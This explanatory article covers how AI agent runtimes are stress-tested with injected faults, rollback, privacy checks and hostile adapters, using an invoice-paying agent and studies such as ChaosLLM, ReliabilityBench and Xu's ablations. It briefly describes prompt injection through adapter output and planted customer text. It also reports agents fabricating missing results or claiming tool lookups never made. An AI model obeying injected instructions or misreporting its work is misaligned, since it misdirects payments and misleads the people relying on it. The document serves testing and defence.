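# Stress tests for AI agent runtimes: what tests of faults, rollback, privacy and hostile adapters measure

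## What an agent runtime is and how it is stress-tested

An agent runtime is the software around a language model that turns the model's proposals into actions. It holds the agent's state, checks permissions, calls tools and records each action. A language model alone produces only text, but a runtime can use that text to send an email, alter a customer's file or move money. A failure at the wrong moment can do lasting damage even when the model chose the right action. Developers look for such failures with four kinds of stress test. They break the tools and model calls that an agent relies on, restore the agent to an earlier state, track where private data goes, or connect the agent to components that attack it.

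### One payment, from proposal to record

Suppose a company runs an agent that handles supplier invoices. The agent reads each emailed invoice, asks someone in finance to approve it, and pays it through the company's bank. A paper merchant sends an invoice for €1,840.

The language model reads its instructions, the invoice and a list of available tools, then outputs a structured request to call the payment tool with a specific account number, amount and invoice number. No money has moved yet. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime that developers can embed in their own applications. Its main distinction is between proposing an action, as the model has done here, and authorising its execution, which is the host application's role.

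The runtime then checks permission. The payment tool is on the model's list, but the agent may not be allowed to use it for this payee and this amount. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) requires that the agent have permission for the specific resource, that the action fall within the limits of the current task, that any approval required by policy be in place, and that the budget cover the work. No condition can substitute for another, so if the agent lacks permission to use the bank account, the finance clerk's approval does not grant it.

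Zhang's runtime then records what it is about to do, rechecks the permissions, and only then calls the adapter, the plug-in component that connects a runtime to an outside tool or service. The adapter puts the request into the bank's format and sends it, and the bank debits €1,840. The debit is the effect, a lasting change outside the runtime. The runtime records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown, and the model reads the result and proposes its next step. The "unknown" label exists because the bank can make a payment and its reply can still get lost.

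Similar controls can apply when an agent only reads data. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that fetches a quarterly report for a draft. The architecture narrows the set of documents before any reach the agent, and it gives the model placeholder tokens instead of sensitive values.

Many adapters follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as an open standard for connecting AI systems to data sources. A developer puts a service behind an MCP server, and an application connects to that server through a client. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the application, or host, enforces security policy and consent.

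### The five parts of a stress test

The workload is the set of tasks the agent performs during the test, such as processing a batch of fifty approved invoices. The stressor is the condition the tester imposes, such as a lost reply from the bank. The oracle determines whether each outcome was right. The metric combines these results into a number, and the pass rule sets the value it must reach.

The runtime's own record makes a poor oracle. If the runtime crashes between the debit and its final entry, the record shows an unfinished payment while the bank shows a finished one. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, therefore kept the oracle in a database on the target's side, separate from the runtime's ledger, and counted a duplicate whenever that database held more than one effect for the same action. (Xu's team built both, so the separation is technical and not institutional.)

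Some studies set no threshold that a runtime must meet. Xu, for example, compares configurations of a runtime with each other. Zhang set a pass rule for a group of live workflows. Every recorded run had to satisfy the safety checks and send no action twice, and the share of completed work had to reach a minimum that Zhang had set beforehand.

For the invoice agent, the five parts might look as follows. The numbers are invented.

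| | Faults | Rollback | Privacy | Hostile adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Pay 50 approved invoices | Pay 50 approved invoices, saving state before each payment | Pay 50 invoices and answer suppliers' questions about them | Pay 50 approved invoices with an attacker's adapter connected |
| Stressor | The bank pays, but its reply never arrives | The tester restores the state from before the payment | A supplier asks about a late payment while other suppliers' bank details are in the mailbox | The adapter returns text that instructs the agent to use a new account number |
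| Oracle | The bank's ledger | The bank's ledger | A check of every outgoing message, tool call and log for planted bank details | The bank's ledger, against the approved account numbers |
| Metric | Share of invoices with exactly one payment | Share of restored runs with a second payment | Share of runs with a leak | Attack success rate, and share of honest invoices that the agent pays |
| Pass rule | 50 of 50 | None | None | No payment to the attacker, and at least 48 honest payments |

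The faults column is an example of fault injection, in which a tester deliberately causes a failure at a chosen point and observes the response. Chaos testing applies the same technique to a whole running system. *UndoBench* (2026) includes a wire transfer whose acknowledgement gets lost, which is similar to the case in the table. Idempotency and reconciliation are the two protections that matter in such cases. Idempotency means that repeating a request has no further effect after the first. It usually depends on sending a key with the request and on the bank honouring that key. Reconciliation means that the runtime checks with the bank, after the failure, whether the payment took place.

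A rollback test starts from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of selected state. Rolling back restores that copy. The recovery boundary is the set of components whose state the checkpoint covers, and rolling back changes nothing outside it. In Zhang's runtime, the boundary includes the agent's memory, messages and tool settings but not outside services, so a restored agent may have no record of a payment the bank has already made. Getting the money back requires compensation, a new action that offsets the earlier effect, such as a refund.

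In a privacy test, a leak is a flow of information to a recipient or place that the norms of its context do not allow. The paper merchant's account number, for example, has to reach the bank but must not reach a rival merchant. An oracle that searches for the number without checking the recipient will therefore raise false alarms.

The usual metric for hostile adapters is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. An agent that never pays anyone would have an attack success rate of zero, so the pass rule in the table also requires honest payments. The rate also depends heavily on the attacker. Static attacks are fixed before the attacker knows the defence, while adaptive attacks change in response to it.

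*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) divides the subject a little differently. It describes a helpdesk assistant that faces four recurring stressors: untrusted input, faults in connected services, privacy and consent rules, and long chains of handoffs between agents. The list does not include rollback, and long handoff chains test how agents plan and coordinate at least as much as they test the runtime.

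### Testing the runtime alone or the whole agent

A tester can examine the runtime without a live model by taking proposals from a script or a recording, so the runtime receives exactly the same request to pay €1,840 in every run. *Metis* (2026), which describes a runtime for software agents, argues for experimenting on the runtime independently of the model. Xu did this by collecting 96 responses from two models on 24 constructed cases and replaying them against seven configurations of one runtime, for 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. No trial called a model, so chance variation in a model's output cannot explain a difference between configurations.

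Such a test checks whether the runtime does the right thing with a given proposal. Zhang's scripted suite has 33 tasks, each with a list of allowed and forbidden effects, and Zhang writes that it "isolates Runtime mediation rather than model judgment". Conformance suites, which are fixed lists of scripted cases with expected outcomes, usually belong in this group too. For instance, the Model Context Protocol project reports a 100% conformance pass rate for its official Ruby library. That figure is evidence that the library follows the specification in the listed cases, but it doesn't show whether an agent using the library would pay the wrong supplier.

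An end-to-end test uses a live model to check more broadly whether the agent as a whole pays the right invoices without doing harm. Zhang ran these tests separately from the scripted ones. In one workflow, the agent operated a customer portal through a real browser. It had to ignore an instruction planted in a customer's text, issue a single partial refund, and read the order back to confirm the result. Zhang gave separate scores for safety and usefulness. If the model attempts a forbidden call and the runtime blocks it, the run counts as safe, though the agent may still fail the task.

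Live models make testing harder. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that the same test may pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the system. Several outcomes may also be equally acceptable, so the pass criteria have to allow for variation and still catch real errors. Live models are also expensive to run. Zhang's four live workflows used about 3.9 million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) over 12 runs in total, by the provider's count. Replaying a stored response uses none, which is a large part of why runtime-only studies can report thousands of trials.

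A live model may also never meet the stressor. In *ChaosLLM*, Iannillo made tools hang and found that, in every run that still ended with a correct answer, the agent had not called the blocked tool. Such runs provide evidence about the model but don't show how the runtime would handle a hang. Recordings have a different weakness because they cannot react to a fault. If the reply to a payment request is lost, a live model may read the error message, conclude that the payment failed, and propose it again with a slightly different reference. The runtime may then treat it as a new payment. A recording will include this second proposal only if the tester thought to record it.

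### Origins

Engineers were deliberately injecting faults into systems long before AI agents existed. Huo and colleagues cite a 1990 paper by Jean Arlat and colleagues on fault injection as a way of validating dependable systems, and the basic scheme has changed little. Xu summarises it as injected faults, activation and observations, which is close to stressor, workload and oracle. Software fault injection uses code in place of the physical damage that earlier testers caused. The test program raises an error at the point where a disk might have failed, or kills a process between two steps. Netflix applied the idea to its live service. Its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off the company's servers at random, so that teams had to build services that could survive the loss. *Chaos Engineering*, a 2016 article by Ali Basiri and colleagues, describes the wider practice.

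Chaos tools of this sort act on servers, containers and network links, and Iannillo argued in 2025 that they miss an agent's control flow. *ChaosLLM* instead injects faults into the calls between model and tool, using a thin wrapper that makes the tool unreachable, slow, silent or wrong. In early 2026, ReliabilityBench applied chaos engineering to single agents, and MAS-FIRE set out a taxonomy of faults for multi-agent systems. Paduraru and colleagues proposed combining fault injection with a runtime control that allows, rewrites or blocks each action before it takes effect. Everyday practice lags behind this research. Huo and colleagues cite a survey of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests dealt with security, performance, resilience, privacy or policy compliance, and most of those concerned security. The runtime studies by Xu and Zhang both inject faults against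 local stand-ins for outside services, rather than testing in production as Netflix does.

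## Tests in which tools and model calls fail

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a cause of trouble, such as a currency service that sends last week's exchange rate. An error is the wrong state that a fault produces inside the system. If the invoice agent uses the old rate to convert a supplier's bill from dollars, the wrong amount in its draft payment is an error. A failure occurs when the system delivers incorrect service, which in this case means that the agent pays the wrong amount. The runtime might prevent the error by rejecting any rate more than a day old, or a clerk might prevent the failure by noticing the odd amount and refusing approval. A fault-injection test introduces a fault and looks for a failure, to measure how well the checks in between work.

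### Announced and silent faults

An announced fault comes with a signal that something went wrong. A request may time out, the bank's server may return an error code, or the bank may enforce a rate limit, refusing further requests because the runtime has sent too many. Ordinary program code can recognise these signals, wait and try again without the model's help.

A silent fault produces a reply that looks normal. For example, a list of unpaid invoices may stop after the twentieth entry, an account balance may be a week old, or an amount may have one wrong digit. Because the runtime sees no error, it doesn't retry, and the model plans its next steps using the bad data.

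Whether a fault is silent depends partly on the runtime. If the reply also includes the expected number of invoices, a runtime that counts them will detect that some are missing. An empty reply is harder to judge, because it may mean either that the service lost the data or that the company owes nothing.

*ChaosLLM* gave an early comparison of these cases. Iannillo tested three OpenAI models on five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, with five kinds of fault. Each model ran every combination of task and fault three times, for 225 runs in all, and each fault lasted for the whole run. The outcomes below are totals for the three models.

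| Injected fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer, no warning | Timeout | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool unreachable | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow reply | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No reply at all | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| Obviously garbled reply | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly wrong reply | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |

Most runs ended without an answer when a tool never replied, which a user would at least notice. But when the tool's reply was slightly wrong, more than half of the runs ended in a wrong answer with no warning. (Iannillo's text reports 26 such runs, but the published table adds up to 24.) The models are now old and the tasks were easy enough to solve without a tool, so the counts themselves are weak evidence about current agents.

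### Finishing the task and failing safely

Some faults make a task impossible. If the bank is offline all afternoon, the best the invoice agent can do is tell the clerk that the paper merchant's invoice is still unpaid. Reporting it as paid would be far worse, but both outcomes count as zero in a plain success rate.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts robust and brittle agents using the example of a research assistant whose search service goes down. A robust agent retries, tries another search engine, and notes in its report that one source was unavailable. A brittle agent may treat the outage as proof that no results exist, or invent the missing content. The paper's fault metric divides accuracy under faults by accuracy without them, capped at 1. It does not distinguish a fabricated answer from an honest "I could not find out", because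 both count as wrong, but a separate compliance score does penalise fabrication.

Iannillo's outcome categories separate wrong answers from error messages. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) similarly reports policy violations separately from success. Its 6,800 tasks have replayable faults and limits on steps, calls and retries. For the invoice agent, a tester would want at least three counts: invoices paid correctly, invoices left unpaid and reported as such, and invoices paid wrongly or misreported.

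### Repeated runs, reworded requests and injected faults

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines fault injection with two other sources of variation. One is repeated attempts at the same task, scored with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts. Gupta took this metric from τ-bench, an earlier benchmark of simulated customer service. (The title page is dated January 2025, but the paper appeared in January 2026.)

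If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, pass^k would equal p^k. An agent with a 90% success rate would then succeed twice in a row 81% of the time and eight times in a row 43% of the time. This formula doesn't hold for the average across tasks when they differ in difficulty. An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest scores 50% on single attempts, and its average pass^k is also 50% for every k. An agent with an even chance on every task scores 50% on single attempts too, but its pass^8 is about 0.4%. An operator could safely give the first agent the tasks it can do, but couldn't safely leave the second alone with any task.

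Gupta's full measure, the "reliability surface" R(k, ε, λ), is the average pass^k over all tasks when the tester rewords the instructions with intensity ε and injects faults with intensity λ. At ε = 0, the wording is unchanged. At 0.1, the tester swaps synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the conditions, and at 0.2 adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and mid-task corrections. These changes preserve the meaning of the request, so the agent should leave the system in an equivalent final state. The oracle therefore checks that state, for instance whether a confirmed flight reservation exists under the right passenger's name, and ignores how the agent phrases its answer.

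The injector wraps every tool call and works in four steps.

1. Draw a random number and use it to select a fault, or no fault.
2. If there is no fault, run the tool and return its reply.
3. If the fault is one that a retry can overcome, such as a brief timeout, return an error message without running the tool.
4. For any other fault, run the tool and return an altered reply, such as stale data.

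At λ = 0.2, the highest level that Gupta tested, the injector's settings give each call a 17.5% chance of a fault. Half of the faults are timeouts or rate limits, and the other half are partial, stale or restructured data.

In the third step, the injector returns a timeout without calling the tool, so the request cannot have booked a flight or charged a card, and retrying is always harmless. Real timeouts can also occur after the service has acted, and retrying then could repeat the booking or charge. A high score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that an agent handles those timeouts well.

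### What 1,280 episodes can show

Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each task ran twice for every combination of three rewording levels, two fault levels and two agent designs, for a total of 480 episodes per model. The ReAct design alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its own failures. A further 320 episodes compared fault types, bringing the total to 1,280.

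The best-known result, a drop in Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, measures the effect of rewording, not of faults. Both groups include runs with and without injected faults. Each group has 160 episodes, so successes fell from 155 to 141. Fourteen extra failures are a visible effect, but the episodes come from the same 20 tasks, so they are less informative than 160 separate tasks would be.

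The effect of the faults themselves is much less clear. Gupta reports that faults lowered ReAct's score by 7.5 percentage points and Reflexion's by 10.0, and concludes that self-reflection may amplify the damage. The same paper reports identical drops for rewording, from 97.5% to 90.0% for ReAct and from 96.3% to 86.3% for Reflexion. Either the two effects are the same size for both designs, or one pair of numbers is in the wrong place. The pass^2 of 84.0% for faults and rewording combined also doesn't fit the stated design, which has 40 pairs of attempts at each point of the surface, so every value should be a multiple of 2.5%.

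In the comparison of fault types, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 episodes with timeouts only, 78 of 80 with partial replies only, 77 of 80 with a mixture and 75 of 80 with rate limits only. Gupta calls rate limiting the most harmful fault, with a success rate 2.5 percentage points below the mixture's, but that is a difference of two episodes. Even the widest gap, between one failure with timeouts and five with rate limits, would arise by chance about one time in five if the two faults were equally harmful and the episodes were independent. The data also can't support Gupta's suggestion that variety among faults may help agents adapt.

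Many of the runs may have had no faults. Gupta counted 38 recoveries from 47 announced faults for ReAct and 35 from 52 for Reflexion, which is again a small basis for ranking the two designs. Gupta advises expecting 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but no production data supports this advice, since every episode ran in a simulation. Both models are also several generations old. *ReliabilityBench* is more useful today for its design than for its scores.

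### Newer models and mostly announced faults

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because other researchers had found mistakes in them. They also used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They injected faults into API and tool calls with a probability of 20%.

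The injector picks timeouts for 30% of the faults, server errors for 25%, rate limits for 20% and network errors for 15%. These announced faults make up 90% of the total. The remaining 10% are partial replies (5%), malformed replies (3%) and empty replies (2%). A runtime that parses replies would catch many of the malformed ones. The injector never returns data that is plausible but wrong.

The faults had little effect on most models. Fault robustness was mostly close to the maximum of 1.0 on τ-bench and remained high on GAIA, while robustness to reworded prompts varied widely between models. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that models "handle genuine technical failures gracefully" yet have trouble with paraphrased prompts.

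The injector's own code offers a less surprising explanation. In the published pseudocode, the injector reacts to a fault by retrying the call itself, up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%. Only then does the agent see the fault, which works out at about 2.1% of calls. On a task with ten calls, the agent has a 19% chance of seeing any fault. An agent that failed every task in which it saw one would still keep about 81% of its fault-free accuracy. Partial, malformed or empty replies would reach it in roughly one call in 480. (The description next to the pseudocode attributes the retries to the agent, so the program that produced the results may have worked differently.)

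On this reading, a score near 1.0 is largely a result of the retry code. A runtime that retries well deserves credit, but the score then provides little information about how the models respond to faults, and even less about how they respond to silent faults. Rabanser and colleagues point out that their set of disruptions is narrow and that most models reach the ceiling.

### How an average hides a silent fault

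Weighting faults by how often they occur is reasonable if the aim is to predict an overall success rate, but misleading when rare faults do the most damage. In an example with invented numbers, two invoice agents each meet 1,000 faults, 900 announced and 100 silent. Every announced fault an agent handles badly leaves an invoice unpaid, with a message to the clerk, and every silent fault it handles badly leads to a wrong payment.

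| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Announced faults handled correctly | 891 of 900 (99%) | 837 of 900 (93%) |
| Silent faults handled correctly | 40 of 100 (40%) | 94 of 100 (94%) |
| Overall score | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Invoices left unpaid and reported | 9 | 63 |
| Wrong payments | 60 | 6 |

The two agents have the same overall score, but Agent A makes ten times as many wrong payments. If an unpaid invoice costs €10 in clerk time and a wrong payment costs €1,000, Agent A's mistakes cost €60,090 and Agent B's cost €6,630.

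The average becomes a worse guide as silent faults become rarer. If they account for only 10 of the 1,000 faults, Agent A scores 98.4% and Agent B 93.0%. Agent A now looks clearly better, although it still makes about six wrong payments and Agent B makes fewer than one. Testers can avoid this problem by running enough trials of each fault type, even the rare ones, and reporting the results for each type separately. They can then take frequencies and costs into account.

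Fault frequencies also need a source, such as a company's logs of past calls to its bank. Faults injected during tests would distort those counts if they were mistaken for real ones. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) produces wrong content, bad timing and replies that break the expected format, and it marks each injected reply in a header to distinguish it from real faults in the logs.

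### Results for silent faults

*AgentCheck* (2026) offers the clearest recent comparison. It is a testing tool that sits between an agent and its MCP tools and changes the tools' replies. It ran five agent configurations against twelve fault types, ten times each. The agents passed 184 of 200 tests with faults in a tool's execution, but only 95 of 200 with faults in the quality of the data. The two Gemini configurations each passed all 40 tests with execution faults and only 19 of 40 with data faults. The weakest configuration, based on a Llama model, passed 26 of 40 with execution faults and 13 of 40 with data faults. If execution faults were weighted nine to one, close to the mix that Rabanser and colleagues used, the average pass rate over the five configurations would be about 88%, which would hide the agents' failure on more than half of the data-quality tests.

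Model calls can fail in the same ways as tools. AgentChaos, a tool by Gou Tan, Zhensu Sun, Jieke Shi and colleagues (2026), intercepts the web traffic between an agent and its language model and alters the model's replies, without changing the agent's code. It has 65 fault configurations. Of these, 48 apply one of six basic faults (server errors, timeouts, empty replies, replies cut to 30% of their length, corrupted characters and wrong formats) to either the text of a reply or the tool call inside it. The fault occurs once, on every call, at random on 30% of calls, or on the first three calls. The other 17 configurations combine faults or place them at set positions.

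According to the project page, truncated and empty replies do more harm than crashes, because agents detect a crash and retry, but they accept a truncated reply as the model's real output. This agrees with the pattern in *AgentCheck*, but the page gives no scores by fault type, so readers can't check the ranking. The page also reports that automatic diagnosis, which tries to identify the injected fault from the agent's output, was right in only 4.3% of truncation cases, compared with about 50% overall. If that holds up, operators will often blame the model for a broken connection. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 recorded runs for studying this problem, with the fault labels removed and each faulty run paired with a fault-free run on the same input.

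The AgentChaos page makes the bolder claim that an agent's robustness depends on its architecture and not on its choice of model. MapCoder, which passes work through a fixed sequence of stages, did lose by far the most with all four models tested. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, its success rate fell by 46 to 49 percentage points, while the other three systems lost 15 to 24. But the page's table shows that the ranking of the systems changes with the model, although the page claims it is identical for every model. EvoMAC, which improves its solutions over several rounds, lost the least of the four with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Seed-1.8.

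The largest drops in success rate on the page, up to 62 points when a fault hits every call and up to 86 when faults combine, need careful reading because an agent whose model never returns a usable reply cannot finish any task. Such an agent should stop and report the problem, and the drop in success rate doesn't show whether it did.

### When to believe a tool

Despite its name, *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests models with working tools. It has 750 questions that require a tool and 250 that models should answer directly. For the 750, the tool returns a value that conflicts with what the model has probably memorised, such as a different share price. The model passes if it calls the tool and uses the returned value. The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, did so in 86.3% of cases, and the average was 75.0%.

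Most of Grok-4.3's misses came from never making the call, which it failed to do in 11.8% of cases. In 1.7%, it called the tool and then ignored the result. Two smaller models that Soni left out of the ranking, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no valid tool calls, though the software that parses mistral-7b's calls may be partly responsible. Several of the two models' answers still cited a tool and gave plausible values. An oracle that checks only the final answer could count such a reply as a genuine lookup, so Soni's oracle checks the record of executed calls.

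Soni's scoring in *ToolFailBench* rewards agents for trusting tool results, while the slightly wrong replies in Iannillo's *ChaosLLM* penalize them for it. An agent that believes every tool would never ignore a result in the first test, but it would pass on every corrupted number in the second. If it distrusted surprising values instead, it would handle corrupted numbers better and real price changes worse. An agent can't tell from the value alone which response is right, so a test that offers no other evidence can only measure how readily a model believes its tools.

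To test judgement, a tester has to include unexpected values that are real and others that are corrupted, and supply evidence that distinguishes them. For the invoice agent, half of the unexpected bank balances could be real and match a transaction list, and the other half could be corrupted and contradict it. An agent or runtime that checks the list can get every case right, while one that always accepts or always rejects the balance will get half of them wrong.

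## Tests of actions whose outcome is unknown

The invoice agent asks the bank to pay the paper merchant €1,840. After thirty seconds without a reply, the runtime stops waiting, and it cannot distinguish between three cases. The request may never have reached the bank, the bank may have paid but its reply was lost, or the request may still be in a queue, in which case the bank will pay in a minute or an hour.

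If the runtime sends the request again, the merchant receives the money twice in two of the three cases. If it marks the invoice as paid and the request never arrived, the merchant gets nothing and nobody looks for the missing payment. Stopping does no further damage, but a clerk has to find out where the money is. The runtime could also request a refund to be safe, but the money might never have left the account.

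*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes these reactions formally. Its model separates the effects that occurred in the world from the runtime's observations of them, so "unknown" describes the runtime's information, not the payment. A runtime that acts on an unknown outcome can cause three anomalies: a duplicated effect, a missing effect, and an "orphaned compensation", which is the blind refund. The refund counts as an anomaly even if it turns out to be correct, because the runtime was guessing. Trofimov and Novikov argue, without a full proof, that no protocol can both settle the invoice and rule out such errors unless the bank provides an authoritative way to find out what happened. Databases that share a transaction can also be in doubt for a while, but they then run a recovery procedure together, which an outside service usually doesn't take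 part in.

### Comparing two records

Xu's *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* defines the possible outcomes by comparing the target's record with the runtime's. The definitions apply to the invoice agent as follows.

| Outcome | Bank's ledger | Runtime's record |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate effect | More than one payment for the same action | Any |
| Lost effect | No payment | Completed |
| Orphaned effect | A payment | No final entry |
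| Ambiguous outcome | Payment or no payment | The runtime cannot determine which |
| Unresolved state | Payment or no payment | Still in progress after an attempt to recover |
| Recovery | Agrees with the runtime's record | Correct final entry after a restart, without a person's help |

(An orphaned effect here is a payment without a record, which is different from Trofimov and Novikov's orphaned compensation.)

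A tester can find duplicates from the bank's ledger alone, but also needs the runtime's record to detect the outcomes in the other rows.

### Keys, ledgers and reconciliation

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the payment company uses idempotency keys to handle repeated requests. Stripe saves its first response under the key that the client sent. If the client repeats the request with the same key, Stripe returns the saved response without charging again. If the repeat has different parameters, Stripe returns an error. In version 1 of its API, Stripe may delete keys after 24 hours, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new.

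The key must stay the same for every attempt at one action and differ between actions. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute it partly from the time period in which the call occurs. If a runtime restarted and recomputed such a key in a later period, the bank would treat the retry as a new payment. *UndoBench* computes the key from the task and the call's arguments, so two intentionally identical calls within one task would count as one. For the invoice agent, the merchant's name and the invoice number together would make a better key, if the runtime stores it before sending the request.

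An idempotency key prevents a second payment but may not reveal whether the first one happened. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* describes cases where a charge may have gone through even though the server returned an error. Version 1 of the API saves that error and returns it for every retry with the same key. Stripe advises developers to treat the outcome as undetermined and look up the payment. If a request has still produced no result after 24 hours, it advises them to stop retrying, investigate, and contact support if they can't establish what happened. Version 2 tries to finish failed work when it receives a retry, which removes some of these cases.

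An action ledger is a runtime's durable record of what it has tried to do. Xu's full runtime reserves a ledger entry and marks it as in flight before sending the request, then marks it as complete afterwards. After a crash, the in-flight entries identify the actions whose outcome is unknown. They don't show what happened, because the ledger looks the same whether or not the bank paid. *UndoBench* tested a local journal that could not query the target. Among tasks that the agent completed when there was no fault, the journal recovered from 43.9% of lost replies, compared with 42.8% for a runtime that simply retried.

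Reconciliation queries the target to find out whether the action took effect. The result can be yes, no, or not yet known. The check also has to cover the contents of a record. In an invoice-recording task by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, an interrupted write could leave a row with some fields missing, so their check looked for the row and compared its invoice number and amount.

### Removing one safeguard at a time

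Xu's preprint of November 2026 tests what each mechanism contributes. The full runtime rejects actions without valid permission, keeps a ledger, sends keys that the target honours, reconciles after a crash, and seals its evidence so that later changes are detectable. Of the three simpler baselines, the first runs actions even without valid permission, the second rejects such actions, and the third rejects them and keeps a durable log of authorisations. Three ablations each remove one part of the full runtime: the ledger functions, reconciliation or evidence sealing.

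The target is a local database with three operations: adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and moving a case from one state to another if it is still in the expected state. The ten fault classes are:

- invalid or outdated permission
- a crash after the ledger reserves an entry
- a crash just before the effect
- a lost or delayed reply after the effect
- a crash after the effect but before the ledger records completion
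- an error while saving evidence
- a failure to record completion
- a pause or forced stop
- a repeated request
- tampering with the evidence

Windows and Linux each had 7,513 trials, 4,000 of them with no injected fault. The main results were the same on both systems. The denominators of these results differ because each comparison covers different faults.

| Configuration | Duplicate effects | Orphaned effects | Ambiguous outcomes |
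|---|---|---|---|
| Each simple baseline | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Full runtime without ledger functions | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Full runtime without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full runtime | 0 of 300 | 0 of 170 | 0 of 100 |

Without reconciliation, the runtime never repeated an effect in these trials. But whenever it crashed between the effect and the ledger's final entry, it could not determine whether the effect had happened. In the invoice example, the bank has paid once and the key blocks a second payment, but the invoice stays "in progress" until someone investigates. A test suite that counts only duplicates would give this runtime the same perfect score as the full runtime.

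Adding a count of ambiguous outcomes still wouldn't reveal the failures of the runtime without ledger functions, which scored zero on both counts. That runtime recorded none of its 170 effects as complete and recovered in 200 of 300 trials, while the full runtime recovered in all 300. Xu removed several ledger functions together, so we can't tell from the experiment which matters most.

Some of these results follow almost directly from the design. A runtime that writes no completion entries cannot have one for a finished payment, and a runtime that never queries the target after a crash is unlikely to determine whether an action took effect. The experiment is therefore more useful for showing that the mechanisms do different jobs in working code than for estimating how often agents fail. The hundreds of repeated trials provide less evidence than the same number of distinct cases would, because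 they reuse the same 24 cases.

The duplicate rate also depends on the choice of operations. In a follow-up experiment with lost and delayed replies, each baseline repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials. These were all the trials that added an alert or updated a ticket. No trial that changed a case's state repeated the effect, because the target refused the second change when the case was no longer in the expected state. A bank that refused to pay an already settled invoice would give similar protection. The count can also overstate the harm, because writing the same value to a ticket a second time may leave it unchanged.

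### Unfinished work and slower execution

The full runtime saves evidence after the target has acted, and it will not mark the action as complete without that evidence. When Xu injected errors into the saving step, 75 of 100 actions on each platform ended with missing evidence and an unresolved state. In 25 paired trials, the least protected baseline produced one effect and finished, while the full runtime also produced one effect but didn't finish. (Over all 200 comparable pairs, the full runtime still did better, with 175 correct completions against 49.)

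When evidence of an action's outcome is missing, it seems reasonable to leave a payment open for a clerk to check, but it may not be reasonable to block a routine status update. Xu treats whether to block in such cases as a policy choice that the runtime should make explicit, and a test's pass rule would have to reflect that choice.

The full runtime handled 3.0 operations per second on Windows and 41.9 on Linux, about one-seventh of the 20.6 and 318.8 handled by the least protected baseline. The slowdown would hardly matter for an invoice agent that waits several seconds for a model before each payment, but it might for a busy shared runtime. The baseline with a durable log ran at about half the speed of the one that only rejected invalid permissions. Its outcomes were no better in the nine comparisons that covered both, so the log did not help a runtime that could not use it to recover.

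### How far the results reach

The invoice agent at the start faced a lost reply. Xu's original trials couldn't test this fault properly because they lacked receipts to show whether the harness had really dropped or delayed the reply. Xu rightly set aside the 500 affected observations on each platform as unknown, since a trial in which the fault never happened would have looked like a success.

The follow-up experiment ran with receipts and showed the same pattern. Without reconciliation, the outcome was ambiguous in 100 of 100 trials on Linux and 99 of 99 on Windows, where one other trial failed to start. The full runtime repeated no effects and resolved every outcome. But Xu designed this experiment after seeing the first results and reused the same inputs, so it does not independently confirm them.

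The oracle's separate database protects against errors in the runtime's ledger, but one team built the runtime, the target and the oracle, so a mistaken assumption shared by all three could go undetected. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, its code and full records are not public, and Xu discloses a patent on a related architecture. The tests ran on single machines, with a target that honours keys and without a live model that could react to a fault by changing the request.

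### When checking the target is not enough

Reconciliation works poorly if the target's answer is out of date. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this with nine live models, six simulated services and 25,930 episodes, and judged the results against a ledger of committed effects. The six strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes where the reply to a completed request was lost, and they usually checked the service before trying again. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes, with GPT-6 Astra lowest at 25%. The rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice, a case in which the model saw no error and had no reason to check.

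Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose an agent always completes a payment within ten minutes when the original request is lost, which requires sending a second request in that time. If the original request instead takes an hour to arrive, the agent can't distinguish this from a lost request during the first ten minutes, so it still sends the second one. The bank then makes both payments.

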